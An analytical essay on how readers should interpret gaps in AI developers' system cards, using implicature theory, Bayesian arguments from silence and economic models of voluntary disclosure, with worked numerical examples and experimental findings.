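Linguists call this difficulty the symmetry problem. Swanson introduces it with the sentence "Prayer is permitted here". Hearers normally conclude that prayer is not required, because an informed speaker would have said "required" if it were. But the speaker also didn't say "Prayer is optional here", so by the same reasoning prayer is not optional. If it is permitted but not optional, it must be required. The sentence then seems to convey both that prayer is required and that it isn't. Hearers can't settle the matter by comparing how complicated the alternatives are, since "required" and "optional" are about equally simple.

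Swanson's solution begins with both omissions. The speaker lacked sufficient reason to say either "required" or "optional". The speaker may not know which is true, in which case the hearer should draw no further conclusion. If the hearer thinks the speaker does know, she has to choose, and she can use anything she knows about the situation. Learning that prayer is not required is more useful than learning that it is either required or forbidden. Compulsory prayer would also be surprising, and a hint is a poor way to convey something surprising, so the hearer settles on "not required".

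In other situations the tie is resolved the opposite way. When a nurse tells a patient "You can come in now", the patient correctly hears an instruction rather than a choice. The nurse avoids "You have to come in now" because it would sound pushy. Swanson isn't confident that any rule covers every such case, and he treats usefulness, surprise, politeness and the rest as rules of thumb.

These rules of thumb support different conclusions when applied to a system card. A serious concern about autonomy would be surprising, and leaving the category out would be a strange way to announce it, which favours "no concern". But people often omit what they are reluctant to say, and a developer has commercial reasons not to disclose bad results. This favours the mirror argument.

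When an omission could be read either way, an established reporting practice can settle which reading is meant. Davis argues that many implicatures depend on custom. In this view, people use "some" to convey "not all" because other speakers already do, and they pick up the habit without instruction. People who regularly write and read one kind of document can develop their own customs.

Under exception reporting, people mention only adverse findings, so silence normally means that they made none. If a clinic tells a patient it will phone only if her blood test is abnormal, she can take a week without a call as good news, because the clinic would have reported a concern but not a clean result. Under favourable-only reporting, people mention only reassuring findings, so silence is a bad sign. Letters of reference come close to this. Few teachers write that a pupil is bad at philosophy, so a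 teacher's silence about the pupil's ability in the subject strongly suggests that it is poor.

The fullest system cards report both good and bad news. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, gives bad news on two categories and good news on the third.

Someone used to such cards should therefore expect the developer to report either a concern or a clean result. When she finds neither, the natural conclusion is that one of the shared assumptions was wrong. Perhaps the developer has no result, because it never ran the test or the test was inconclusive. Perhaps it has a result, but something outweighed its usual habit of publishing. It may also have relied on tests of another model, as OpenAI very likely did with GPT-5.4 Pro. The reader learns only that something unusual happened, which doesn't favor "concern" or "no concern" over the other.

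Custom also varies from one developer to another, so readers have to look at the developer's own record. Swanson allows for this with "extended implicatures," which arise from a long series of works. His example comes from Charles Mills, who asked why Kant never wrote on the personhood of Black people and why John Stuart Mill never condemned English colonialism. A philosopher of human rights didn't have to discuss these subjects in any single book, but leaving them out of a lifetime of books conveys that he thought them less important than what he did write about. Similarly, xAI's repeated omission of automated AI research may well convey that the company gives the subject a low priority, but it conveys nothing about how xAI's models would do on a test.

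### Doubts about what readers expect and what developers know

Omitting a category implies that no concern was found only if it is clear to both the company and its readers that the card would report any concern. With system cards this is often unclear, because companies hedge their commitments and sometimes drop categories, as OpenAI did with persuasion.

A card also has several audiences. A safety researcher who knows the framework expects a section on autonomy, but a manager who wants software to process invoices has never heard of the category. The same omission can therefore imply something to the researcher and nothing to the manager.

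In a remark on another subject, Grice observes that people often give information, as they give money, without knowing what the recipient will do with it. If a detail would let hearers answer a wide variety of questions for themselves, he says, the speaker should presumably include it. Whether a model can carry out long and consequential tasks without direction is surely such a detail, because it bears on security, supervision and liability. A developer that leaves it out therefore has a weak excuse in saying that it couldn't foresee what every reader would want.

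The assumption that the developer knows the result is weaker still. In the case of the letter, it is beyond doubt because the teacher taught the pupil. A developer may not have run the test, or may have run it and been unable to interpret the outcome. Anthropic was close to the latter with Opus 4.6 and automated AI research. A reader who can't assume that the developer knows is like the traveller asking about the South of France. She can conclude only that the developer was not in a position to say more.

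Leaving a category out doesn't show that no concern was found, even when the developer's published framework includes that category. A developer that publishes a framework with three categories has told everyone that it intends to test all three. It seems right that readers may presume it did, and that it should have said so if it didn't. The developer is therefore open to criticism for its silence about a missing test, but the reader still doesn't know what a test would have found.

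### Doubts about whether the developer would have spoken

The premise that the developer would have reported a concern faces the most objections, because companies have many reasons to keep quiet. Swanson discusses the journalist Douglas Blackmon's interview with a U.S. Steel spokesman about the brutal convict labour of late nineteenth- and early twentieth-century Alabama. Asked whether convicts were buried at a particular site, the spokesman replied "Possibly, quite possibly", but said he was unable to tell Blackmon that they were. A plain yes would have exposed U.S. Steel to liability.

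The spokesman avoided saying that there were convicts at the site. His professional obligations are enough to explain this, so we can't infer from it what he believed. He also avoided saying that there might *not* be any, which would have been a natural hedge and wouldn't have harmed his employer. Swanson infers that he left it out because he didn't believe it. The spokesman thus conceded that the convicts were there while remaining able to deny having said so.

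Readers can apply the same method to a system card by asking which of the missing statements the developer had an outside reason to avoid. If they know that a company's lawyers discourage it from publishing alarming results, they can infer very little from the absence of a reported concern. They can infer more from the absence of a clean result, because lawyers have less reason to remove one. Known legal caution therefore favours the mirror argument. But if a developer can't describe its biological tests without helping an attacker, it may have to withhold good results as well as bad ones, and the omission then favours neither reading.

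Swanson holds that a person coerced into silence implicates at most that he lacked sufficient reason to speak, and that hearers must not read consent or denial into it. His cases, such as sexual coercion, are far graver than corporate disclosure, but a developer bound by secrecy laws is in a distantly similar position. The comparison doesn't extend to a developer that keeps quiet for commercial reasons, since it could have chosen to speak. Swanson adds that people who could easily have made themselves clear, and didn't, often convey that clarity was not worth the trouble, which fits the complaint about GPT-5.4 Pro.

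Another objection is that a company has no single mind. The staff who ran the autonomy tests may not have written the card, and lawyers and press officers may have edited it. Perhaps nobody at the company considered what readers would infer from the missing section. Grice's conditions require a speaker who thinks hearers can work out what he means, and the card may have no such speaker.

Swanson denies that implicature needs so much intention, since people can implicate things by accident. In his example of a group doing this, several diners would like hot sauce, but none of them wants to be the one who sends the waiter on a special trip. The waiter asks whether they need anything else, nobody speaks, and everyone comes to accept that no one wants anything. Together the diners have conveyed something none of them believes. A committee can easily produce a card that does the same. A company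 also answers for the sentences in its card even when no one employee would have written all of them, and it is hard to see why it should not answer for what those sentences suggest as well.

A developer also can't disown an implicature just because it wasn't cooperating with its readers. A sceptic could object that a company describing its own product has mixed motives, while Grice's reasoning starts from a presumption of cooperation. But as Davis points out, people implicate things to their opponents all the time. A defendant who is asked whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery might answer that he took his mother to the hospital that day. The prosecutor doesn't presume that he is being helpful, but still understands that he is denying he was there. Such cases are a problem for Grice's explanation of implicature.

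A developer also can't defend itself by saying that nobody was fooled. Swanson observes that a hearer who knows a speaker is bluffing, or lying by means of an implicature, can still properly criticise him for it. What the speaker conveyed doesn't depend on whether the hearer believed it. A researcher who suspects that a developer hid a bad result can therefore still object that the developer suggested all was well. But she must first show that it did suggest this. If the developer only left the category out, she must point to a practice that favours this reading of the omission over the alternatives.

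### Conveying something and deceiving someone

A developer can also mislead people without conveying anything to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's widely accepted definition of making a statement. Roughly, a person states something when he utters an expression and intends his hearer to believe that he means it in one of its standard senses. A developer that leaves autonomy out of its system card has uttered no expression about autonomy, so it has made no statement about it and, if lying requires a false statement, hasn't lied.

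Not everyone accepts that lying requires this. In *Lying and omissions*, Fallis thinks that staying silent may be a lie when others can interpret the silence as communication. The clinic that promised to phone with bad news would be a good candidate if it got an abnormal result and deliberately didn't call. Fallis also holds that half-truths and other deceptive omissions can be as misleading and dangerous as outright lies.

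Lycan is more cautious about silence. In *The morality of deception*, he says that people often imagine a sliding scale from lying through misleading and withholding information to a mere lack of transparency. He agrees that one can sometimes deceive by keeping silent, but he argues that the scale has a large and principled break. He also finds no good argument that lying is, other things being equal, morally worse than deceiving by implicature. If he is right on both points, a developer gains little moral credit for suggesting a falsehood instead of stating it, and it matters a good deal whether its omission suggested anything.

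Sanford Goldberg explains how silence might deceive without meaning anything. He considers listeners who hear a claim and don't object. As Klieber reports his view, such a listener does not *mean* that he accepts the claim, because to mean something in Grice's sense is to intend that others recognise the intention. Goldberg compares silence with two of Grice's own cases, in which someone tries to make others believe something without telling them anything. In one, someone leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene of a crime so that the police will suspect that man, which works only if they don't realise what he is doing. In the other, a parent leaves out a vase that the child broke so that the other parent will find it.

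Goldberg nevertheless thinks that people are entitled to draw conclusions from silence. By default, a speaker may assume that a listener who says nothing has not rejected his claim. This doesn't hold if the exchange isn't cooperative, or if the listener had stronger reasons to keep quiet than to object, such as serious harm to himself if he spoke. Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, criticises the theory as out of touch with the world, and Klieber quotes her point that exceptions to a default should be unusual. If people often have good reasons to stay silent, the default will seldom apply.

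Goldberg's principle is about listeners, so it doesn't transfer directly to a developer that omits a topic from its own document, but the handkerchief example does. A developer with a worrying result for autonomy might foresee that most readers will take a blank for reassurance, and hope that none of them will ask about it. It would be deceiving them, but not communicating with them in Grice's sense, because its plan depends on concealing its intention. Lackey's criticism also transfers. Developers have commercial and legal reasons for silence at every release, so readers are entitled to infer very little from it.

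*Your Silence Speaks Volumes* (Klieber, 2021) applies to silence Jennifer Saul's distinction between utterer-implicature, which is what a speaker tries to convey, and audience-implicature, which is what hearers take the speaker to convey. The distinction helps to sort out who is responsible for what. If a developer forgot to paste in the section on autonomy and readers felt reassured, there was an audience-implicature but no utterer-implicature. There could also be an utterer-implicature without an audience-implicature, if staff who were not allowed to publish a bad result left a conspicuous gap in the card to warn experts, and the experts didn't notice. Klieber also points out that silence leaves room for denial. The developer can claim to have meant something other than what readers inferred, or nothing at all.

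### The four releases

In Release 1 the developer published no card. If it had never published one, readers had no particular expectation of a card, and its silence carries no implicature. If it had promised a card or always published one before, its silence implicates that it lacked sufficient reason to publish this time. This may not count as an implicature under Grice's own definition, because the developer has said nothing, but Tamburini and Klieber would count it as one. "No concern" is an especially poor reading here because it would have to apply to biology, cyber and autonomy together, and clean results in all three would have been excellent advertising for the developer.

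Readers can infer more from Release 2. The developer went through its categories in order and stopped after two, so anyone who knows the framework will expect the last one. The omission implies that the developer lacked sufficient reason to report on autonomy. Whether it suggests more depends partly on the two reported results. If either showed no concern, the developer evidently doesn't report only bad news, and readers can't assume that silence means no concern was found. If neither showed a concern, readers might start to wonder whether the developer publishes only good news. If both were alarming, the developer may be reporting only problems, and "no concern" becomes a fair guess. With only two results, it remains a guess until readers have looked at earlier cards.

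Release 3 adds the sentence "we assessed the model under our framework and judged it safe to release", which makes the reassuring argument much stronger because readers can now interpret a statement instead of silence. The framework covers autonomy, and a cooperative developer that had skipped testing it would have said that it assessed the model under *part* of its framework. The sentence therefore implies that the developer tested autonomy and found nothing there to prevent release. This is still weaker than "no concern", because frameworks allow developers to release models with serious capabilities once safeguards are in place, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4. If the developer never tested autonomy, the sentence misleads readers, although the developer may be able to defend it as literally true.

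In Release 4 the developer states that it did not test autonomy. This removes both the suggestion that it tested and found nothing and the suspicion that it is hiding a result. The statement creates a smaller expectation, because readers will want to know why the developer skipped a test in its own framework. If it gives no reason, it suggests that it lacked sufficient reason to explain. Readers may then wonder whether it ran out of time or preferred not to know, which a few more words would have made clear.

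## What a careful reader can infer from a gap

A missing category can be evidence about a model, whatever the developer meant by leaving it out, just as a dark house in the evening is evidence that the family is out. The developer of Release 2 conveyed at most that it lacked sufficient reason to report on autonomy. A reader who wants to know whether the model is dangerous can set that aside and compare how often developers omit such a category when something is wrong with how often they omit it when nothing is wrong.

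### Bayes' rule for silence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines those two frequencies with what the reader believed beforehand. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, use it in the form of odds. For a system card it becomes:

odds of a concern after the silence = odds before the silence × P(silence | concern) ÷ P(silence | no concern)

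P(silence | concern) is the probability that the developer would say nothing about the category if the model had a worrying capability, whether or not anybody has found it. P(silence | no concern) is the probability that the developer would say nothing if the model had no such capability. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. If the ratio is below 1, silence should make the reader less worried, and if it is above 1, more worried. If it is exactly 1, silence shouldn't change how worried she is.

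Young and colleagues illustrate a ratio of 1 with Bertrand Russell's china teapot, which orbits the Sun and is too small to detect from Earth. We would have no evidence of the teapot whether or not it existed, so having none is no reason to revise our beliefs. But when someone accused of infidelity doesn't answer, the missing denial supports the accusation, because a person with any reluctance to lie is more likely to deny a false accusation than a true one.

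Logic textbooks often class reasoning from missing evidence as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. A stock example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) argues that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound, and that some arguments of this kind are legitimate. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) gives the example of calling a drug safe because no one has found side effects. This is reasonable only if researchers ran tests that would have revealed side effects. The same condition applies to inferring that a model has no autonomy problem because none has been reported.

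### When an argument from silence is strong

People can draw conclusions from what a list omits only if the list is reasonably complete. If a railway timetable doesn't show a stop at Hatfield, passengers can safely conclude that the train doesn't stop there. Philosophers call this kind of completeness epistemic closure, and Hahn and colleagues argue that it comes in degrees. Suppose the organiser of a staff picnic says that Smith hasn't declined. We can conclude that Smith is coming if everyone has replied, but not if nobody has replied yet.

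System cards fall between these extremes. A developer with a public framework has published its list of categories in advance, but it may have hedged its promise to report on them. Readers also need to know whether the card lists every concern (exception reporting) or every reassuring result (favourable-only reporting).

Historians have faced this problem for longer, because much of what they know about the past depends on what chroniclers chose to write down. Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, describes three conditions that John Lange drew from handbooks of historical method in 1966:

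1. A document exists that doesn't mention the event.
2. Its author intended to list every event of that kind.
3. The author could not have overlooked this one.

Release 1 has no document, so it fails the first condition. A developer that hedges may fail the second, and one that never ran the test fails the third, since it could easily have overlooked the capability. Lange thought arguments from silence are only ever suggestive. Duncan makes a similar point about Sherlock Holmes, who infers from a dog's silence that it knew the horse thief. Holmes never rules out that the dog was asleep or drugged, just as a reader of Release 2 can't rule out that nobody ran the test.

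Timothy McGrew replaced such conditions with probabilities. As Milstead explains in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, the method estimates how likely it is that the author would have noticed the event, that he would have recorded it, and that the record would have survived. Multiplying the three gives a rough value for the chance that we would have heard of the event if it had happened. If we start out 50% confident that it didn't happen, and each of the three probabilities is 90%, silence raises our confidence to 79%. If each is 67%, our confidence stays below 60%.

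What a gap in a system card implies depends on whether the developer's tests would have caught the concern, whether the developer would have published it, and whether the reader would have found it. A reader can miss a published concern even when the developer is quite open, as someone who read only the short card for Gemini 4 Argon would.

McGrew's method needs one change before it fits system cards. Milstead assumes that if an event didn't happen, the author would almost certainly not mention it. That is fair for historians, since few chroniclers note that a battle didn't take place. But developers do publish results that show no dangerous capability, so a reader also has to estimate how often they would leave such results out.

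Silence in a second-hand account is even weaker evidence. Milstead examines a Victorian argument that Papias, an early bishop, didn't know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the historian Eusebius never reports that Papias mentioned them. The argument depends on six probabilities, three for each man, and if each is 60%, the silence is almost no evidence. A reader who relies on a news story about a system card is in much the same position.

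People sometimes treat everyone's silence as evidence, dismissing a rumour because they would have heard about it by now if it were true. Sanford Goldberg calls this support for a belief "coverage". Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, explains that coverage requires informants who quickly discover and report such facts, and whose reports reach the person who holds the belief. He thinks it works for the broad outlines of important public matters, but not for small details or esoteric topics.

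Readers would probably have heard if a released model had caused a disaster, but they have no reliable way of discovering a company's internal test results. They can even miss public facts, such as the lack of a card for GPT-5.2 Pro. Developers add to their cards after publication, so a gap on release day is weaker evidence than the same gap six months later.

### The speaker's motives

A reader can estimate the two probabilities in Bayes' rule by considering what the developer wants people to believe. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) do this in *Damned by Faint Praise*. In their example, which is much like Grice's letter of reference, a maths teacher praises only James's punctuality and manners. The teacher is well informed and would like to help, so he is more likely to mention James's maths if it is good. The omission therefore counts against James. It would not if the letter came from a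 tutor who met him once a term and knew nothing about his maths, or from someone who preferred to pass on bad news.

Young and colleagues also account for the penalty for lying. In their model, a strongly biased source speaks when it believes what it wants others to believe. When it believes otherwise, it lies if the pressure to be accurate is weak and stays silent if the pressure is strong. Silence is therefore most revealing when the source is knowledgeable, has a stake in the matter, and can't safely lie.

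An AI developer seems to fit this description. It would like readers to think there is no concern, it knows its AI system better than outsiders do, and it could face legal trouble for a false statement. Under this theoretical model, its silence would be a bad sign, and a worse one if the penalties for false statements were tougher. But a developer that didn't test for autonomy knows little about it, so it may be less informed than it seems. It may also have reasons not to disclose a clean result, which the theoretical model doesn't allow for.

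### A worked example

The following invented numbers show how much a reader's inference depends on the developer's reporting practice. Suppose a reader of Release 2 thinks there is a 20% chance of a concern about autonomy. She also thinks there is a 70% chance that the developer tested for it, whether or not there is a concern, and she assumes that any tests were accurate.

Suppose there are 1,000 such releases, with a concern about 200 of the models and none about the other 800. Developers test 140 of the 200 and 560 of the 800, which leaves 60 and 240 untested.

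Suppose developers report by exception, publishing 95% of adverse results and 10% of clean ones. They then hold back 7 of the 140 adverse results and 504 of the 560 clean ones. Adding the untested models gives 67 silent releases with a concern and 744 without. The chance that a silent release has a concern is therefore 67 out of 811, or about 8%.

The formula gives the same answer. The odds of a concern start at 1 to 4, or 0.25. The silent group includes 67 of the 200 models with a concern and 744 of the 800 without one, so the likelihood ratio is 0.335 ÷ 0.93, or about 0.36. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives odds of about 0.09, or a probability of 8%.

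Under favourable-only reporting the two publication rates change places. In a third practice, full reporting, developers publish 90% of both kinds of result.

| Practice | Silent, with a concern | Silent, without a concern | Chance of a concern | Chance that no test was run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception reporting | 60 + 7 = 67 | 240 + 504 = 744 | 67 ÷ 811 = 8% | 300 ÷ 811 = 37% |
| Favourable-only reporting | 60 + 126 = 186 | 240 + 28 = 268 | 186 ÷ 454 = 41% | 300 ÷ 454 = 66% |
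| Full reporting | 60 + 14 = 74 | 240 + 56 = 296 | 74 ÷ 370 = 20% | 300 ÷ 370 = 81% |

The same silence can therefore more than halve the reader's worry, double it, or leave it unchanged. If she thinks exception reporting and favourable-only reporting are equally likely, the two effects cancel and her estimate returns to 20%. Under full reporting, she learns that the developer probably didn't run the test, but nothing about the model.

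Even under favourable-only reporting, a concern is still less likely than not, because so many silent developers have nothing to hide. If every developer had tested, the chance of a concern given silence would be 82% under favourable-only reporting and about 1% under exception reporting. Silence is therefore much stronger evidence when a reader knows the developer ran the test, though whether it is evidence for or against a concern depends on the reporting practice.

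The assumption that the tests are accurate matters less. If they missed 30% of real concerns, the chance of a concern after silence under exception reporting would be 12% instead of 8%.

It matters more whether developers are equally likely to test dangerous and harmless models. Suppose they avoid tests that they expect to go badly, so they test only 50% of the models with a concern and 75% of the others. They still test 70% overall, but if they report every result, the chance that a model with no reported result has a concern is 30%. If they instead focus on the models that worry them most, testing 90% of the models with a concern and 65% of the others, that chance falls to 10%. A gap can therefore be informative even when a developer publishes all its results, depending on how it chose what to test.

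### Learning the practice from the card

Readers rarely know a developer's practice in advance, but the published results provide some evidence of it. Suppose the reader of Release 2 starts out thinking the three practices are equally likely, then looks at the biology and cyber results.

If one published result is adverse and the other clean, full reporting becomes by far the most likely practice. A developer that reports fully would publish such a pair 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), while a developer with either one-sided practice would do so less than 10% of the time (0.95 × 0.1). A careful reader's estimate for autonomy stays at 20%. If both published results are clean, she should suspect favourable-only reporting, and her estimate rises to about 32%. If both are adverse, it falls to about 12%.

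This calculation treats the categories as unrelated, which they probably aren't. A model with alarming results in biology and cyber is likely to be a capable one, which makes a concern about autonomy more likely too. The two adverse results may therefore offer no real reassurance. Earlier cards from the same developer are a better guide to its practice, because they show how it handles both adverse and favorable results across several models.

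### Why there should be no silence to interpret

According to a well-known argument in economics, developers with good results should never be silent. Its classic sources include *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981). Milgrom imagines a salesman with several pieces of data about his product. He may conceal any of them or be as vague as he likes, but he can't misreport. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect that he is withholding something, she responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that whatever he withholds is very unfavourable. His best response is to disclose everything.

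Economists call the process behind this result unraveling. Suppose a test for autonomy gives a score from 1 (alarming) to 5 (reassuring), and all five scores are equally likely. Suppose also that a developer benefits in proportion to the score readers believe its model has.

1. If every developer is silent, readers assume the average score of 3. Developers with a 4 or a 5 do better by disclosing.
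2. Readers then know that a silent developer has a 1, 2 or 3, for an average of 2. A developer with a 3 now does better by disclosing.
3. That leaves scores of 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so a developer with a 2 discloses as well.
4. Only developers with a 1 are still silent, and readers correctly assume the worst.

Restaurant hygiene grades should work the same way, as VoxEU explains. Once the restaurants with an A display it, those with a B gain by displaying theirs, because it shows they didn't get a C.

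Unraveling is the extreme form of the suspicious reader's argument, in which she concludes from any gap that the developer had the worst possible result. Actual markets don't work this way. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) point out that most restaurants don't post their hygiene grades unless they have to, and that universities often publicise only the rankings in which they do well. Most of the Chinese models that SemiAnalysis reviewed had no safety disclosure, but it would be absurd to conclude that all of them were as dangerous as a model could be.

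Unraveling can fail because readers don't draw the inference, as Jin and colleagues found in their experiments. It can also fail when every reader is perfectly rational, and economists have several explanations for this.

### Why developers may stay silent anyway

#### The cost of disclosure

Robert Verrecchia argued in 1983 that companies withhold some information because disclosing it is costly. Suppose publishing a score hurts a developer as much as losing 1.75 points would. A developer with a 5 still discloses, because the 3.25 it is left with is better than the 3 that readers would otherwise assume. Readers then value silence at 2.5, the average of the remaining scores. A developer with a 4 would be left with only 2.25 if it disclosed, so it stays silent and unraveling stops. The silent developers then include some with fairly good scores as well as those with bad ones.

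Publishing test results in a system card takes staff time and risks revealing commercial secrets or leaking test questions. This is true even when the results are clean, which makes a gap less suspicious. But writing one sentence that gives a test's conclusion takes little effort, so these drawbacks explain missing details better than they explain a missing category.

The safeguards and delays required after a designation are different because they affect only developers with bad results. If developers stayed silent mainly to avoid them, silence would be a strong sign of a concern.

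Leaving a result out of the system card doesn't spare a company the cost of safeguards. OpenAI's framework, for instance, requires them once the company decides that a model has reached the threshold, whether or not it publishes that decision. To save the money, the company would have to break its own policy in private or avoid reaching the decision, which it could do by testing lightly or by treating an ambiguous result as below the threshold. The cost therefore gives a company more reason to avoid finding out whether a model has reached the threshold than to hide what it has already found.

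The motive is also strongest the first time a developer's models approach a threshold. Once the company has built safeguards for one model, it can apply them to the next with much less work, and may prefer to treat that model as High without settling whether it is. A gap is more suspicious in a category where the developer has never designated a model High, because doing so would require building new safeguards.

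#### Doubt about whether the developer knows

Ronald Dye's 1985 explanation is that buyers may not know whether the seller has any information. Suppose that 30% of developers never ran the autonomy test, as in the worked example, and that disclosure is free again. Readers assume that an untested model would score 3 on average. Developers with a 3 or more still disclose. The silent group contains untested models as well as those that scored 1 or 2, so its average is about 2.3, and a developer with a 2 is better off staying silent.

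Dye's theory fits system cards well. Many readers can't tell whether a developer ran a test, and a developer with a bad result benefits from their uncertainty. Silence is therefore a bad sign, but a much weaker one than under complete unraveling. A developer that didn't run the test can avoid this suspicion by saying so, as in Release 4. If readers believe the developer, and it didn't skip the test because it expected bad news, their estimate returns to 20%.

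#### The choice not to test

A developer can also choose not to test for a capability. Jin and colleagues cite an argument by Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite (1985) that sellers may decide not to collect data on their product's quality to avoid later demands to disclose it. An AI developer has an extra reason not to test, because a bad result could force it to make an expensive designation.

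A developer's decision not to run a test is evidence of a concern only if the developer had some idea how the test would turn out. Developers usually do, because they have seen how the previous model did and their staff use the new one before release. If they avoid tests that they expect to go badly, a gap makes a concern more likely, as in the variation where the chance of one rose to 30%.

Ignorance also hurts the developer, which needs to know what its models can do in order to improve and sell them. An unexpected capability can disrupt its work, as the Hugging Face incident did at OpenAI. Deliberate ignorance therefore more plausibly explains why a developer has not formally evaluated a capability than why it knows nothing about it.

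#### Litigation and future expectations

Jin and colleagues also mention work by Iván Marinovic and Felipe Varas, in which the risk of litigation leads a drug company to keep quiet about possible health risks, and this can lead it to withhold good news too. An AI developer may similarly worry that, if its model later causes harm, plaintiffs' lawyers will quote its clean autonomy result in court. If its own lawyers want to publish as little as possible, good or bad, silence is about equally likely with and without a concern, and readers should stay near 20%. If they object only to publishing adverse results, the developer is in effect practising favourable-only reporting.

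A company may even withhold a good result to avoid raising expectations for its next report. Jin and colleagues summarise Michael Grubb's argument that disclosing good news today makes it harder to explain silence later, when the news may be bad. A developer that publishes its first autonomy section will face questions if the next card lacks one. A missing category is therefore weaker evidence of a bad result if the developer has never reported on it, though this doesn't excuse dropping a category that it used to report.

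#### Disagreement about what counts as good news

The unraveling argument depends on everyone agreeing which results are better. People may not agree about dangerous capabilities, since a skill that worries a regulator can attract a customer. Some customers of GPT-6 Cyber presumably want it for the abilities that earned it a Critical rating. A developer thus has less reason to hide a high score in cyber than in biology, because few customers will pay for a model that can help a novice make a pathogen. All else being equal, a gap in biology is more worrying than a gap in cyber.

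### Results that are too dangerous to publish

A developer may withhold a result because publishing it would help an attacker. Whether its silence is a sign of danger depends on what would be hazardous to publish. If the test itself is sensitive, for instance because its questions contain classified information, the developer has the same reason to withhold the result whether the model did well or poorly. If the danger lies in what the model produced, such as a working protocol for making a pathogen, the developer will mostly be withholding successes, so its silence suggests that the model is capable.

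Suppose developers withhold half of their adverse results as hazardous but only 5% of their clean ones, and publish everything else. In the 1,000 releases above, they withhold 70 adverse results and 28 clean ones. Including the untested models, 398 releases have a gap and 130 of those involve a concern, so a reader who finds a gap should put the chance of a concern at about 33%.

If developers instead announce when they have withheld a result as hazardous, she can separate those 98 releases from the untested ones. The chance of a concern among them is 70 out of 98, or 71%. An honest notice can therefore reveal much of what the developer wanted to keep secret, which is a real reason not to publish one. A developer can avoid this problem by following a fixed rule that withholds the same share of good results as bad ones. The estimate then stays at 20% even when she sees a notice.

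Secrecy of this kind rarely requires omitting a whole category. A developer can publish its designation and withhold the protocols, test questions and model outputs. The designation alone might still tell attackers which model to try, so the argument for silence is strongest when the safeguards are not yet ready. But releasing a model without adequate safeguards is a more serious problem than what its card says, and attackers can try the model themselves once it is released.

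## How readers interpret missing information

Economists and psychologists have tested how people respond when someone leaves out information. Many don't notice the omission. Most of those who do treat it as mildly bad news, but the missing information is often worse than they suppose. In a few settings, people instead take silence as reassurance or assume the worst.

### A game with a secret number

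Jin and colleagues tested the theory of unraveling on 324 people at a Harvard Business School laboratory. Each person played 45 rounds. In each round, a computer paired the players at random, drew a number from 1 to 5 and showed it to only one of the pair, the sender. The sender could report the number or stay silent, but could not lie about it. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number to the nearest half.

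Receivers earned more when their guess was closer to the true number, and senders earned more when the guess was higher. A guess of 5 earned the sender 110 points, a guess of 3 earned about 57, and a guess of 1 lost the sender 29. Reporting was free, and the instructions said that a blank screen meant the sender had chosen not to report. If unraveling worked, every sender with a 2 or more would report it, and receivers would guess 1 when they saw a blank screen.

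Senders with good numbers behaved as the theory predicts. About 95% of those with a 4 or a 5 reported their number, as did more than 80% of those with a 3. Only 44.5% of senders with a 2 and 11% of those with a 1 did so. In the appendix to the published article, Jin and colleagues (2021) give separate figures for one version of the game, in which the rate for a 4 or a 5 was slightly lower, at about 93%.

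In that same version, receivers who saw a blank screen guessed 2.28 on average, so senders with a 2 benefited from hiding it. The hidden numbers averaged 1.80. Receivers did take the silence into account, since they guessed well below 3, the average of all five numbers, but they moved about 60% of the way from 3 to 1.80.

### Why receivers guessed too high

After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked the players how often senders had reported each number. Receivers knew that almost nobody reported a 1. But in the version above, they thought about 28% of senders with a 2 had reported it, when about 43% had. They also underestimated how often senders reported a 3. They therefore overestimated how many blank screens came from senders with a 2 or a 3. Senders did not make this mistake, and on average they predicted the receivers' guesses correctly.

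The receiver has the harder task. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* explains that she has to imagine each value the sender might hold and what he would do with it. The sender only has to compare his number with the guess he expects from her. Many players who played both roles reasoned well as senders but still trusted silence too much as receivers.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the error, because receivers did no better when Jin and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten. Sympathy for the sender doesn't seem to explain it either. At New York University, they also had 26 students guess again when their guesses no longer affected anyone else's pay. If sympathy had been raising the guesses, the average should have fallen, but it rose slightly. With so few students, that rise could easily be chance.

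The error also appeared in other groups. Among the 212 students who played at New York University, receivers were more suspicious of silence than those at Harvard, but senders also hid worse numbers, so the receivers overestimated by nearly the same amount. When 84 people played with numbers from 1 to 10, the average guess after silence was 3.4 and the average hidden number was 2.6.

### What it took to learn

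In one version of the game, the players saw the true number, the receiver's guess and their own payoff after every round. Receivers who had guessed too high then lowered their next guess, and by the last 15 rounds they had almost stopped overestimating. In a 2018 draft, Jin and colleagues wrote that play in this version eventually converged on the predicted result. They are more cautious in the abstract of the 2021 article, saying only that many receivers are too trusting "in the absence of repeated feedback".

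Without that feedback, 45 rounds of practice made little difference. In the 2018 draft, telling receivers what share of senders had reported each number also had no significant effect, and their guesses afterward rose slightly if anything. The same information had improved guesses and disclosure in the 2015 draft, which drew on different sessions, so the researchers recommended providing it in their VoxEU article about that draft. A published tally of silent releases, such as SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese models, may therefore do little by itself to change how people interpret the next one.

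People who read system cards are mostly like the players who received no feedback. If a card omits autonomy, they will seldom find out what a test showed, and they may never learn whether the developer ran one. An incident might eventually reveal the capability, but probably long after readers have decided whether to use the model.

### Films that critics couldn't see

Film studios usually show a film to critics before it opens, but sometimes they don't. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) examined 1,414 films that opened widely in the United States between 2000 and 2009. Studios withheld 163 of them from critics before release.

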